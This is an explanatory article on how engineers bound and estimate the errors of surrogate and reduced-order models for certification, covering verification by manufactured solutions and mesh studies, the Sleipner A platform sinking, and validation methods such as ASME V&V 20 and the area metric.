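# Validation domains and error bounds for surrogate and reduced-order models, in engineering certification and in AI interpretability

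## Surrogate models and the errors that separate them from reality

A surrogate model is an approximation that engineers use in place of a computer simulation because it runs in a small fraction of the time. The simulation, known as the *full-order model*, solves equations of physics at up to millions of points and may take hours. Designers have long used surrogates to narrow down large numbers of candidate designs, where a wrong answer does little harm because someone will check the chosen design later. Using one to help show that an aircraft or a reactor is safe is harder, because a regulator will want to know how wrong the surrogate can be, for which questions and under which conditions.

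### Why engineers need surrogates

In certification, a regulator accepts that a design meets the safety rules. *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group* (Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues, 2025), written on behalf of a group from the German Aerospace Center, Boeing, Airbus and NASA, states that aircraft certification still rests fundamentally on physical testing. The nuclear industry, where tests are dangerous and costly, already commonly certifies by analysis, and aircraft makers would like to certify more by analysis too. But Alonso, who co-wrote a NASA-sponsored guide to the subject, told *Aerospace America* that for many of the situations a regulator asks about, the models are not accurate enough to replace a flight test, and nobody knows their margin of error.

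Testing every case physically is impractical too. Bekemeyer and colleagues pose a modest problem in which a manufacturer wants to add an antenna cover about three metres long to the top of an existing aircraft's fuselage, and must show that its mountings will hold. They ask for calculations at about twenty flight conditions, and add that a real certification might need others. The pressure inside the cover and the stiffness of the joints are uncertain as well. Trying a thousand combinations of these at each condition would produce 20,000 cases, far too many for flight tests.

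Full simulations also soon become impractical. Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, computed the airflow around cars, and one reference run, on a mesh of about 22 million cells, took 6,444 seconds (just under two hours) on 256 processor cores. Their cars came from a public collection of 8,000 designs, and simulating all of them one after another at that rate would take 597 days.

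Training a surrogate can require many runs of the full simulation. Huang and Stuart trained theirs on 4,000 examples. If an engineer must run the full simulation to produce each example, the surrogate saves no computation until it has been used more than 4,000 times.

Surrogates come in a few main kinds. The simplest is a *fitted formula*, often a polynomial, whose coefficients the engineer adjusts to match a set of simulation runs. A *Gaussian process* predicts the output at a new input from the runs at nearby inputs, and supplies a standard deviation that grows with distance from those runs. A *reduced-order model* keeps the original equations but searches a much smaller space for the solution, such as mixtures of twenty typical flow patterns instead of all possible values at a million points. A *neural network* is a very flexible formula with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure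 tunes on examples. Some networks, called neural operators, take in a whole function or shape and return a function, such as the pressure everywhere on a car's surface.

The choice of surrogate depends partly on the data. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, recommend Gaussian processes for a single output with few inputs and few runs, and neural networks for problems with many inputs and plenty of runs. The choice also depends on how reliable the surrogate's uncertainty estimates are. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) excludes neural networks because, in many practical settings, their uncertainty estimates are less reliable than those of the older methods. This is a serious defect for certification, though it may be tolerable in design work.

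Researchers now also study neural networks through simpler approximations, called interpretability surrogates, that people can understand more easily. This raises the same question of how far a conclusion about the surrogate holds for the original network.

### The chain of errors

Three approximations separate a surrogate from the real object, each with its own error. Suppose we want to know the peak stress in a metal bracket under a certain load, and the true value is 100 megapascals (MPa).

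An engineer first writes down a mathematical model, a set of equations with simplifying assumptions, such as that the metal is perfectly elastic and the bolts do not slip. Solved exactly, these equations would give 96 MPa. The 4 MPa difference from the real value is the *model-form error*. Nobody can solve the equations exactly for a bracket of realistic shape, so a computer divides the bracket into small cells and solves an approximate version, which gives 95 MPa. The 1 MPa difference between the exact and approximate solutions is the *numerical error*. Most of it usually comes from the size of the cells (the discretization error), and some from rounding or from stopping an iterative calculation early. The surrogate then approximates the computer's results and gives 94.5 MPa, which adds a *surrogate error* of 0.5 MPa.

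The triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, ties these together:

$$|\text{real} - \text{surrogate}| \le |\text{real} - \text{equations}| + |\text{equations} - \text{simulation}| + |\text{simulation} - \text{surrogate}|$$

With all errors as percentages of the true value, the right-hand side is 4% + 1% + 0.5% = 5.5%. The bracket's total error reaches that limit because all three errors have the same sign. If the simulation had given 97 and the surrogate 97.5, the last two errors would have offset part of the first, and the total would have been only 2.5%. But an engineer who knows only the sizes of the errors cannot assume that they will offset each other, and has to allow for 5.5%.

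So a surrogate within 0.5% of its simulation can still be about 5% from reality. A perfect surrogate would lower the limit only from 5.5% to 5%, so money for this bracket would be better spent on improving the equations. This is easy to miss in the literature on surrogates, where "error" nearly always means the distance to a simulation. *Performance of Neural and Polynomial Operator Surrogates* (2026) warns that errors relative to the true solution of the equations might be larger than the ones it reports. Even those errors would not include the difference between the equations and reality.

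*Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (2025) takes as an axiom that a surrogate's fidelity is strictly below that of the model behind it. This seems right about information, because a surrogate built only from simulation runs contains no information about the real bracket that the simulation lacked. But it is false about the error in every individual prediction, since the surrogate in the lucky version above was closer to the truth than the simulation was.

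The car study shows how large numerical error can be. When Huang and Stuart solved the same airflow equations on a coarse mesh of about 441,000 cells, with fewer iterations, the pressure on the car's surface differed from the fine-mesh reference by 25.9%, averaged over six cars. Their neural surrogate differed from the simulations in its own data set by 12.0% to 13.5% on average, depending on how finely they sampled the surface. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the general rule that a surrogate inherits the limitations of its simulations and introduces additional error, so a surrogate trained on the coarse runs would have inherited their 26% error. All of these percentages are differences from other simulations, not from wind tunnel measurements.

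Bekemeyer and colleagues also separate these errors. Their list of 21 sources of uncertainty for the antenna cover has separate entries for the mismatch between model and reality, discretization error and surrogate error. They leave discretization error out of the exercise because good practice for it already exists, and focus on model-form error. Anyone who uses a surrogate must report its error and carry it through to the final result.

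Their list also includes error in the inputs, which the simple chain does not show. If the engineer has the wrong value for the metal's stiffness, then the equations, the simulation and the surrogate all use it and may still agree closely. In the bracket example, this error would be part of the 4%, and an engineer would need separate evidence about the metal to distinguish it from a fault in the equations.

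### Verification, validation and related terms

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) defines the field's terms in a standard, *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2022). ASME's shorter teaching material, *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), defines *verification* as comparing the numerical solution with the exact solution of the mathematical model, and *validation* as comparing the simulation's result with experimental measurements. Jakeman and colleagues give the usual mnemonic, that verification concerns "solving the equations correctly" and validation concerns "solving the correct equations".

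In the bracket example, verification concerns the gap between 96 and 95. Validation compares the computed 95 with a measured value near 100, so the difference combines model-form error, numerical error and any error in the strain gauge. Engineers verify first because the error from a coarse mesh might otherwise cancel the error from a bad assumption, and the model would pass validation despite both.

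"Validation" has a different meaning in machine learning, where a "validation set" is data held back from training and cross-validation estimates accuracy on data of the same kind as the training data. Jakeman and colleagues insist on the difference. A surrogate may do very well on held-back simulation runs without anyone having compared it with a real object. Even where experiments exist, they support a model only over the range of conditions they cover. This range is the model's *validation domain*.

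A surrogate's accuracy also depends on which output it is predicting. The *quantity of interest* is the output on which the decision depends, such as the peak stress in the bracket or the load on one mounting pin. *Using Deep Operators to Create Spatio-temporal Surrogates for Dynamical Systems under Uncertainty* (2025) reports a neural surrogate that, in its worst test case, was off by 12% at one measurement point and by 47% at another, so it might be accurate enough for a decision that depends on the first point but not for one that depends on the second.

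The *context of use* is a written statement of the question a model will help answer and how much the decision will depend on the model. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (Pathmanathan, 2024) explains how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approaches it. The manufacturer first states a narrow question about the real world, such as whether the device resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected radial loads. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. The context of use then describes the model's role in answering the question. In this example, the manufacturer combines the model's predictions with physical fatigue tests to estimate a safety factor. A model that only supplements such tests has less influence on the decision than one that replaces them.

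An *error estimate* is a computed approximation of the error and may be too small, whereas an *error bound* is a number that the error provably does not exceed, provided that certain stated assumptions hold. Suppose an engineer simulates the bracket at loads 10 kilonewtons (kN) apart and joins the results with straight lines, which makes a very simple surrogate. One more simulation, halfway between two of the loads, shows that the line is off by 0.3 MPa there. This is only an estimate, because the error may be larger at other loads. To get a bound, the engineer needs to know how sharply the stress curve can bend. If its second derivative never exceeds $K$ in size, then by a standard theorem a line between points a distance $h$ apart is off by at most $Kh^2/8$. With $K = 0.04$ MPa per kN² and $h = 10$ kN, the error is at most 0.5 MPa at every load in the range.

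If $K$ is guessed rather than established, the bound is only an estimate. The 0.5 MPa also limits only the difference between the surrogate and the simulation, not the other 5 MPa. Even this kind of bound is hard to obtain for neural operators, which, as Huang and Stuart point out, lack the sharp error results that exist for classical solvers.

### Average error and worst-case error

Most published accuracy figures for surrogates are averages over a set of test cases, and an average can hide a very large error. If a surrogate is wrong by 0.7% on 999 designs and by 300% on one more, the average error is (999 × 0.7% + 300%) / 1000, or almost exactly 1%, and the median is 0.7%. The root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight by squaring them before averaging, is 9.5% and might prompt a closer look. An engineer who spot-checks 100 of the 1,000 designs at random has a 90% chance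 of missing the bad one.

Real surrogates behave similarly, if less neatly. In *A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation*, Wade and Teferra (2026) trained networks at the US Naval Research Laboratory to predict the temperature across a flat region with a random heat source, and tested them on 1,500 cases. One network, a neural operator, had a mean relative error of 0.56%, about the same as a similar published model. Its largest single error was 211 kelvin (K), in a case where temperatures spanned 409 K. The mean error looks small partly because it is measured relative to high temperatures. The edge of the region stays at 700 K, where 0.56% is already about 4 K. The rest of the gap between the mean and largest errors comes from a handful of extreme cases. The largest error of their best network was 29 K, but Wade and Teferra still put its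 worst error at 15.6 times its mean.

Training partly explains these large errors, because it usually minimises an average error, to which rare cases contribute little. Wade and Teferra gave rare cases more weight when training a network on 200 cases, but the network overfitted them. The largest error fell from 16 K to 7 K on the training cases and rose from 77 K to 97 K on the test cases. Huang and Stuart found a similar tail of large errors among their cars, with the largest on a rather tall vehicle whose pressure varied strongly over the hood.

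A surrogate's average error can be enough for estimating the mean fuel consumption of a fleet, where one bad prediction in a thousand may hardly matter. But a certifier usually has to judge a particular aircraft, and a bad prediction for that aircraft matters a great deal. Nuclear safety analysis uses a much stronger measure than an average, the 95/95 statement: 95% confidence that at least 95% of cases stay within a limit. This still allows 50 in a thousand cases to exceed the limit, by any amount. *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (2026) makes this point about surrogates that run on wave-based hardware, where each manufactured device differs a little from the next. A 95/95 statement over the manufacturing tolerances would leave the error of the worst acceptable device unknown. Engineers would have to search for that device deliberately or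 prove an error bound that covers every device within the tolerances.

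## Verification: checking that the equations were solved correctly

A surrogate inherits the numerical error of the simulation it is built from, so engineers need to verify the simulation first. They start with *code verification*, which checks the program for mistakes. They then use *solution verification* to estimate the numerical error in a particular result, since even a program without mistakes produces some error. Roy explains in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* that engineers can generally verify a code once for a given set of options, but must repeat solution verification for every simulation that differs significantly from earlier ones. Code verification has to come first because estimating discretization error makes little sense if the program contains a mistake.

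Code verification does not prove that the code is correct. *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007), a Sandia National Laboratories report, describes the checking of numerical algorithms as fundamentally empirical. Testers run the code and compare its output with a highly accurate solution. Analysing the algorithm on paper is not enough, because the programmer may have implemented it wrongly.

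### Manufactured solutions

A program can be tested on a problem with a known exact answer, but few realistic problems have one, and those that do are often so simple that parts of the equations drop out. Roy gives the example of a fluid between a fixed plate and a moving one. The velocity varies linearly across the gap, so the viscous term, a second derivative, is zero everywhere, and a program with a mistake in that term could still pass.

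The *method of manufactured solutions* avoids this because the tester picks a solution first and then finds a problem that it solves. For example, suppose a rod of length 1 has heat generated inside it and both ends held at zero temperature. Its steady temperature $u(x)$ satisfies $-u'' = s(x)$, where $s$ is the heat source.

1. Choose a solution, say $u = \sin(\pi x)$, which is zero at both ends.
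2. Put it into the equation. Since $-u'' = \pi^2 \sin(\pi x)$, the chosen temperature is exactly right for a rod with the source $s(x) = \pi^2 \sin(\pi x)$.
3. Give the program this source and solve on several meshes. A standard program replaces $u''$ at each point with $(u_{i-1} - 2u_i + u_{i+1})/h^2$, where $h$ is the spacing between points. In theory its error shrinks in proportion to $h^2$, so the method has *order* 2, and halving the spacing should divide the error by four.
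4. Compare the theoretical order with the observed one. With 4, 8 and 16 intervals, the computed temperature at the middle of the rod is too high by 0.0530, 0.0130 and 0.0032. The observed order is $p = \ln(E_{\text{coarse}}/E_{\text{fine}})/\ln 2$, which gives 2.03 and then 2.01. The program passes.

Suppose a typing mistake multiplies the second derivative by 0.99. The errors become 0.0637, 0.0232 and 0.0134, and the observed order drops to 1.46 and then 0.80. With further refinement the order would fall to zero, because the error levels off at about 0.0101. An expert looking at the temperature curve would probably see nothing wrong, and a test that checked only whether the error shrinks would pass the program on these three meshes. Roy therefore ranks the order test as the most rigorous and expert judgment as the least.

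Roy's own, more demanding example uses the equations for frictionless airflow, with density, velocity and pressure built from sines and cosines. The source terms are so long that Roy strongly recommends deriving them with algebra software. Two airflow codes solved the problem on five meshes, from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 points. One code's order of accuracy settled at 2. The other's settled slightly above 2, and refining the mesh further would probably have given a clearer result. The chosen flow need not be physically realistic, since this is a test of mathematics, but it should be smooth. No term in the equations should dwarf another, because a mistake in the smaller one may not show.

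Salari and Knupp, in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, claim that the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. Their blind tests also include mistakes that it cannot expose, and according to Roy, it generally cannot detect those that only make a program slower or less robust. A pass applies only to the options that the tester switched on. The tester must also be able to add source terms to the code. At the time of Roy's review, how to treat shock waves and other sudden jumps was still an open research problem.

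### Richardson extrapolation and the grid convergence index

In a real simulation nobody knows the exact answer, so the engineer has to infer the discretization error from how the result changes as the mesh gets finer. Rounding and unfinished iteration also change the result, and Roy advises keeping the error from each at least 100 times smaller than the discretization error when calculating an order of accuracy.

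Suppose the engineer computes the same quantity on three meshes with spacings $h$, $rh$ and $r^2h$, and gets $f_1$ (fine), $f_2$ (medium) and $f_3$ (coarse). If the meshes are fine enough for the leading part of the error to dominate, a condition called the *asymptotic range*, then

$$f_1 = f^* + Ch^p, \qquad f_2 = f^* + Cr^ph^p, \qquad f_3 = f^* + Cr^{2p}h^p$$

where $f^*$ is the exact solution of the program's equations and $C$ is an unknown constant. Subtracting neighbouring equations removes $f^*$, and dividing the two differences removes $C$:

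$$\frac{f_3 - f_2}{f_2 - f_1} = r^p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{\ln\left[(f_3 - f_2)/(f_2 - f_1)\right]}{\ln r}$$

With $p$ known, the equations for $f_1$ and $f_2$ give an estimate of the exact solution:

$$f^* \approx f_1 - \frac{f_2 - f_1}{r^p - 1}$$

This is *Richardson extrapolation*. Richardson first used it, with hand calculations, on the stresses in a masonry dam.

Suppose a calculation gives 11.60, 10.40 and 10.10 as the spacing is halved each time. The changes are 1.20 and 0.30, and their ratio is 4, so the order is 2. The extrapolated value is 10.10 − 0.30/3 = 10.00, so the estimated error of the finest result is 0.10, a third of the last change. Researchers sometimes report the change as the error, which Roy calls extremely misleading. A 5% change could mean an error of 0.71% with a third-order method and halved spacing, or 9.1% with a first-order method and a refinement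 ratio of 1.5.

The extrapolated value is only an estimate, so engineers put a band around the finest result. Roache's *grid convergence index* (GCI), proposed in 1994, multiplies the estimated error by a safety factor $F_s$:

$$\text{GCI} = F_s \, \frac{|f_2 - f_1|}{|f_1|\,(r^p - 1)}$$

With $F_s = 1.25$, the index is 1.24%, or 0.125 in the units of the result, so the band runs from 9.975 to 10.225. With $F_s = 3$, the band extends 0.30 either side, from 9.80 to 10.40.

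As Roy explains, the true solution is about as likely to lie beyond the extrapolated value as short of it, so a safety factor of 1 would give only 50% confidence. Roache recommends a factor of 3 when there are only two meshes, because the engineer then has to assume the order of accuracy. A factor of 1.25 is for three meshes whose observed order matches the theoretical order. If the meshes are far outside the asymptotic range, no factor is sure to be large enough.

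The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on NASA's website, gives looser guidance, recommending a safety factor of 1.25 whenever there are three or more meshes. Its example is the pressure recovery of a supersonic air inlet, with results of 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050. The observed order is 1.79 against a theoretical 2, and the error band is 0.103%. The tutorial then checks for the asymptotic range with a ratio that should be close to 1, and gets 1.002. This check shows almost nothing, because when the order comes from the same three results, the ratio simplifies to $f_1/f_2$, here 0.97050/0.96854, which is close to 1 whenever the two finest results are close to each other. Comparing the observed order with the theoretical one is more informative, and adding a fourth mesh would be more informative still.

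An observed order above the theoretical one can make the error band too small. If the order in the worked example had come out as 3 with the same last change of 0.30, the factor $r^p - 1$ would have been 7 instead of 3, and the band with a safety factor of 1.25 would have shrunk from 0.125 to 0.054. Xing and Stern (2010), in *Factors of Safety for Richardson Extrapolation*, call such bands unreasonably small and add that there was no statistical evidence that the index achieves 95% confidence. Roy cites two studies of fluid flow in which a factor of 1.25 worked well, but one of them used at least sixteen meshes per case, which few engineers have the computing resources to run. Lockard (2010), at NASA, notes that airflow simulations rarely reach relative errors as small as 0.1%, the level that earlier work had found necessary for the expected order to appear. In three dimensions plus time,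 each halving of the spacing multiplies the work by 16.

So the index is an error estimate, however cautious the factor, and not an error bound.

### What a mesh study cannot detect

The faulty rod program shows a more basic limitation of mesh studies. Its three results at the middle of the rod are 1.0637, 1.0232 and 1.0134, which give an observed order of 2.04, almost exactly what theory predicts. The band with factor 1.25 runs from 1.009 to 1.017, but the true temperature is 1, which lies outside even the band with factor 3. The manufactured solution exposed the mistake because it provided a correct answer to compare against, which a mesh study lacks because it only compares the program's results on different meshes.

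Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, tried this on a realistic problem, the electrical impedance between an electrode touching heart tissue and a grounded box around it. The correct value for the stated equations is 93.95 ohms. Dovelos took a correct 88-line program written by the AI model Claude Opus 5.5, introduced five plausible single-line bugs, and ran each faulty version on meshes with spacings of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 mm. The convergence ratio in the table is the last change in the result divided by the change before it, and a value between 0 and 1 means the results are settling.

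| Bug | Computed impedance (ohms) | Convergence ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Top boundary insulated instead of grounded | 94.16 | 0.40 |
| Tissue and blood conductivities swapped | 136.7 | 0.45 |
| Only the bottom face of the electrode driven | 390.9 | 0.31 |
| Factor of 2π missing from the current | 590.0 | 0.40 |
| Weight for the circular geometry missing | 0.393 | 0.29 |

All five buggy programs converged and passed the mesh study. An engineer with a rough idea of the impedance would question 0.393 ohms, but the insulated boundary produces an error of only about 0.2%. A sixth program, written by a smaller AI model, never solved the equation and left every interior point at zero volts. Its answer was too small by a factor of 1.5 million, yet its results also converged. Dovelos's independent checker, which computes guaranteed error bounds, caught the five bugs and found no support for the sixth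 program's answer. These cases were hand-picked, so they show that a mesh study can pass a wrong program, but not how often this happens.

Code verification would catch some of these bugs. The missing geometric weight changes the equation everywhere, and a manufactured solution should expose it. The insulated boundary could easily go undetected, because the mistake is in how this particular problem was set up, and the tester supplies new boundary conditions along with the chosen solution. Oberkampf and colleagues include human mistakes in preparing and processing data under solution verification for similar reasons. Their example is an analysis with hundreds of materials and thousands of fasteners, where even careful people will get something wrong.

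Dovelos also ran mesh studies with a correct program, the widely used package FEniCSx, and the choice of safety factor still mattered. On a family of meshes with no extra refinement at the electrode's corners, the results converged steadily, but at an observed order of only 1.09. The band with a safety factor of 1.25 ran from 93.5687 to 93.9499 ohms and missed the true value by 0.0004 ohms. Roache's condition for using 1.25 did not hold here, and the band with a factor of 3 contained the true value. A factor of 1.26 would also have been enough. On a second family, with more accurate cells that shrank to a nanometre at the corners, the observed order was 4.8 and the band agreed with the true value.

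The corners matter because the electric field there changes too sharply for ordinary cells to resolve. Thomas, Rumsey and Schwöppe (2015) similarly found that three codes for airflow around a wing section appeared to approach the same solution, but how they approached it depended largely on the mesh near features such as the sharp trailing edge. A trained neural network has no mesh to refine, so even this imperfect test cannot be applied to it.

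### The Sleipner A platform

On 23 August 1991, the company Norwegian Contractors was lowering a 110-metre concrete structure into a fjord near Stavanger, before fitting the deck of the Sleipner A gas platform on top. A wall cracked, water rushed in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the structure sank in 18 minutes. The 22 people on board escaped. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million. The designers had hired Collins and Vecchio to study the failure.

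The base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells. Seawater filled the small triangular gaps between them, called tricells, and pressed on the walls. Norwegian Contractors had calculated the forces with the finite element method, which divides a structure into simple blocks. According to *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004), a study based on company reports and interviews with the engineers, the calculation underestimated the shear force in these walls by about 43%. The team had filled in the tricell's corners to shorten a wall that was too long for its thickness, which cut the number of elements across the wall from six to four. Some of the elements were also skewed.

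The rules for calculating the wall's strength also greatly overestimated it. They predicted failure under 120 metres of water, but the wall failed under about 65. In the terms of the bracket example, the error in the shear force was mainly numerical, and the error in the strength rules was a model-form error. Both made the wall seem safer than it was, so a finer mesh alone might not have saved the platform. Collins and colleagues later re-analysed the wall with a better model of reinforced concrete, which predicted failure at 62 metres.

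Wackers disputes the usual view that the engineers made a fundamental error. They had reviewed the skewed elements, whose angles were off by 13 and 26 degrees, and their handbook reported generally good results for skews of up to 45 degrees. The team corrected some elements elsewhere but kept those in the tricells, and neither the client nor the outside verifier stopped them. This is a fair defence against a charge of carelessness, and Wackers accepts the finding that the forces were wrong. But the checks relied heavily on judgments about whether the mesh looked acceptable, which are no substitute for an estimate of the error in the shear force.

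The software checked several thousand locations under several hundred loads and flagged the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. It never flagged the ends of the tricell walls, because it had underestimated the force there and overestimated the strength. A hand calculation would have been short, since a wall under even pressure with matching supports carries half the total load at each end. Collins and colleagues recommend always making such calculations, however sophisticated the software. The gas field was losing perhaps $1 million a day, so the engineers designed the replacement by hand, using slide-rule-era methods, and had built most of it before the new computer results arrived.

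## Validation: comparing predictions with experiments

After verifying a simulation, engineers validate it by comparing its predictions with experiments. A comparison of one prediction with one test is easy to misread. Any agreement may come from earlier tuning or from errors that happen to cancel, and a second test on a supposedly identical object might give a different result.

### Calibration and validation need separate data

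Most models contain numbers that nobody can measure directly, such as the stiffness of a joint. *Calibration* means adjusting these numbers until the model's output matches experimental data. Suppose a beam sags 10 mm under a load of 1 kN and 24 mm under 2 kN, because its support starts to slip. An engineer assumes that the sag is proportional to the load and calibrates the model on the 1 kN test, so it predicts 10 mm there. This match is no evidence that the model is right, because calibration would have produced it even if the model were wrong. The error shows up only in the comparison at 2 kN, where the model predicts 20 mm, which is 17% too little.

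Roy and Oberkampf's *Validation* (2012) explains that calibration produces a modified model, whose accuracy engineers must still assess when new data become available. The same applies when an engineer repairs a model. If the engineer adds a slipping support to fit the 2 kN test, that test becomes calibration data, and validating the improved model requires a new test.

A neural surrogate needs separate data for training, calibration and validation. Jakeman and colleagues illustrate this with a glacier in Greenland. Researchers first train a network on simulations to predict how fast the ice moves. They then keep the network's weights fixed and calibrate it by finding the friction under the ice that best reproduces measured surface speeds. To validate it, they predict a different quantity, the rate at which the glacier's grounding line (where the ice starts to float) moved in a later period.

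Cross-validation tests a model on held-back data of the same kind as its training data. It helps choose the size of a network, but it cannot reveal an error that all the data share. If glacier simulations leave out meltwater, the held-back runs do too. Splitting experimental data at random has the same weakness, because a badly calibrated gauge distorts both parts.

Even with separate data, a modeller who knows the measured answer may stop adjusting the model once its prediction is close. Roy and Oberkampf therefore recommend a blind comparison, in which the experimenters give the modellers the measured inputs and boundary conditions but not the results. They also want modellers and experimenters to design the test together, so that every input the simulation needs is measured.

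### Comparison error and validation uncertainty

The procedure in ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), usually called V&V 20, starts from the *comparison error*, the simulation result minus the experimental data:

$$E = S - D$$

Both numbers contain errors. If $T$ is the true value, then

$$S = T + \delta_{\text{model}} + \delta_{\text{num}} + \delta_{\text{input}}, \qquad D = T + \delta_D$$

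and subtracting gives

$$E = \delta_{\text{model}} + \delta_{\text{num}} + \delta_{\text{input}} - \delta_D$$

The engineer wants the model error $\delta_{\text{model}}$ but can calculate only $E$. The other three errors are unknown, though the engineer can estimate their likely sizes, called standard uncertainties. The numerical one comes from a mesh study, the input one from varying the inputs and watching the result, and the experimental one from the instruments. Together they give the *validation uncertainty*:

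$$u_{\text{val}} = \sqrt{u_{\text{num}}^2 + u_{\text{input}}^2 + u_D^2}$$

Suppose the simulation gives 105, the experiment gives 100, and the numerical, input and experimental uncertainties are 1, 2 and 2. Then $E$ is 5 and $u_{\text{val}}$ is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, so the model error lies in 5 ± 3, or between 2 and 8, at one standard uncertainty. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a range this wide should contain the model error about 68% of the time. Doubling the uncertainty widens the range to −1 to 11 and raises that to about 95%. The narrower range suggests that the model predicts too high, but the wider one includes zero, so an error of zero is still possible.

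The formula assumes the three errors are independent and so will partly offset each other. In the worst case, they would add up to 5 instead of 3. An engineer who takes $S$ from a surrogate must also include the surrogate's error. With a surrogate uncertainty of 4, $u_{\text{val}}$ rises to 5 and the range widens to between 0 and 10.

A small $E$ is evidence that a model is accurate only if the validation uncertainty $u_{\text{val}}$ is also small. Pereira, Grinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Verification and Validation*, studied the flow past a circular cylinder, a standard test of turbulence models. In the published simulations they surveyed for the same flow conditions, the drag coefficient ranged from 0.6 to 1.8, compared with a measured value of 0.98. The more detailed types of model were no more accurate than the simpler ones. They then ran their own simulations, varying how much of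 the turbulence they resolved and how much they approximated with a formula. The table gives $E$ and $u_{\text{val}}$ as percentages of the measured value.

| Share of turbulent energy approximated | Average drag | Fluctuating lift |
|---|---|---|
| All | +27.1 ± 1.5% | +591.8 ± 57.6% |
| Half | +5.7 ± 32.2% | +195.7 ± 549.7% |
| A quarter | −5.4 ± 3.9% | −1.1 ± 55.9% |

For drag, approximating half the turbulence and approximating a quarter both give a comparison error of 5% to 6% in magnitude. The comparison is almost useless with half, because the model error could be anywhere from −26.5% to +37.9%, but with a quarter the range narrows to −9.3% to −1.5%, which is useful. The +27.1% result is also strong evidence, because it shows that the model is probably wrong. The smallest comparison error in the table, −1.1% for lift, is compatible with a model error of more than 50% in either direction.

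Agreement between a simulation and an experiment "to within the uncertainty" therefore proves little, and careless work makes it easier to reach. In the earlier example, a coarse mesh that raised the numerical uncertainty from 1 to 12 would widen the range to 5 ± 12.3, which includes zero even though the model is no better. Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022), in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard*, stress that the procedure estimates the model error for one quantity under one set of tested conditions and is not a pass/fail test. The engineer then has to compare the whole range with what the decision requires. If the model must be within 10 of the truth with 95% confidence, the original example fails, because its 95% range extends to 11.

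The procedure can also miss errors that happen to offset each other. Pereira and colleagues point out that a fairly coarse version of their model could seem better than finer ones at predicting the length of the swirling region behind the cylinder. The experimenters had measured only the average properties of the turbulence entering the wind tunnel, so the simulated inflow was slightly wrong. This input error and the model's own error changed the predicted length in opposite directions. Pereira and colleagues noticed this only because they had refined both the mesh and the turbulence model step by step.

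In the Sandia presentation *Relationships between ASME VV 10 & 20, AIAA CFD, and Real Space*, Romero (2020) objects that V&V 20 mixes different kinds of uncertainty. Gauge error affects only the test, while a poorly known joint stiffness in the model affects every later prediction. Since $u_{\text{val}}$ includes both, an engineer who adds it to the uncertainty of a later prediction that already allows for the joint stiffness will count the stiffness uncertainty twice. *Estimating Modeling Errors at an Application Point Using Regression* notes that V&V 20 also gives no estimate of model error for untested conditions.

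### Systems that vary from test to test

V&V 20 works best when the quantity being predicted has a single true value. But ten beams made to the same drawing will sag by ten different amounts, and a designer may care most about the weakest beam. In V&V 10, ASME's approach for solid mechanics, engineers compare the whole spread of predictions with that of the measurements.

They first measure how much the inputs vary, for instance by testing several samples of the metal, and run the model many times with inputs drawn from that variation. The results give a *cumulative distribution* $F(x)$, the fraction of predictions at or below each value $x$. The experiments give a staircase $S_n(x)$ that rises by one step per test. The *area metric* is the area between the two curves:

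$$d = \int |F(x) - S_n(x)| \, dx$$

It has the same units as the quantity itself. When there are as many predictions as tests, it can also be found by sorting both lists and averaging the differences between matching entries. Suppose four tests give 98, 100, 102 and 104, and compare three possible models:

| Model | Predictions | Difference in means | Area metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right mean, twice the spread | 95, 99, 103, 107 | 0 | 2 |
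| Mean too high, right spread | 108, 110, 112, 114 | 10 | 10 |
| Mean too high, twice the spread | 105, 109, 113, 117 | 10 | 10 |

The area metric detects excessive spread when the mean is right, which a comparison of averages would miss. But when the two curves do not cross, as in the table when the mean is too high, the spread does not affect the metric. Schwer (2009), in *What is V&V*, a talk on behalf of the V&V 10 committee, lists this as a property of the metric. Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022), in *On the Application of the Area Metric to Validation Exercises*, treat it as a defect and show that even fairly small differences between the means can hide a wrong spread. Their alternative also compares the tests with a reference simulation that has the same mean as the tests. This would separate the two models that score 10 in the table, because correcting their means leaves an area of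 0 for one and 2 for the other.

Engineers using this approach must separate random variation from lack of knowledge. A probability distribution describes well how the strength of steel varies from beam to beam. But if engineers know only that a joint's stiffness lies between two limits, giving it a distribution would assume more than they know. In Roy and Oberkampf's method, engineers instead pick one possible stiffness, run the model over all the random variation to get a probability curve, and repeat for other stiffnesses. The outermost curves enclose a *probability box*. In their example of a nozzle that must produce at least 2,600 newtons of thrust, the box shows that the probability of falling short is between 0 and 22%.

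The distinction between variation and uncertainty can change whether a model is judged accurate. Romero imagines a prediction and an experiment whose probability curves match. If the curves describe real variation among many beams, the model is perfect. If they describe uncertainty about one fixed value, the model probably has some error, because the predicted and true values could differ even though the curves match.

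### One beam under both procedures

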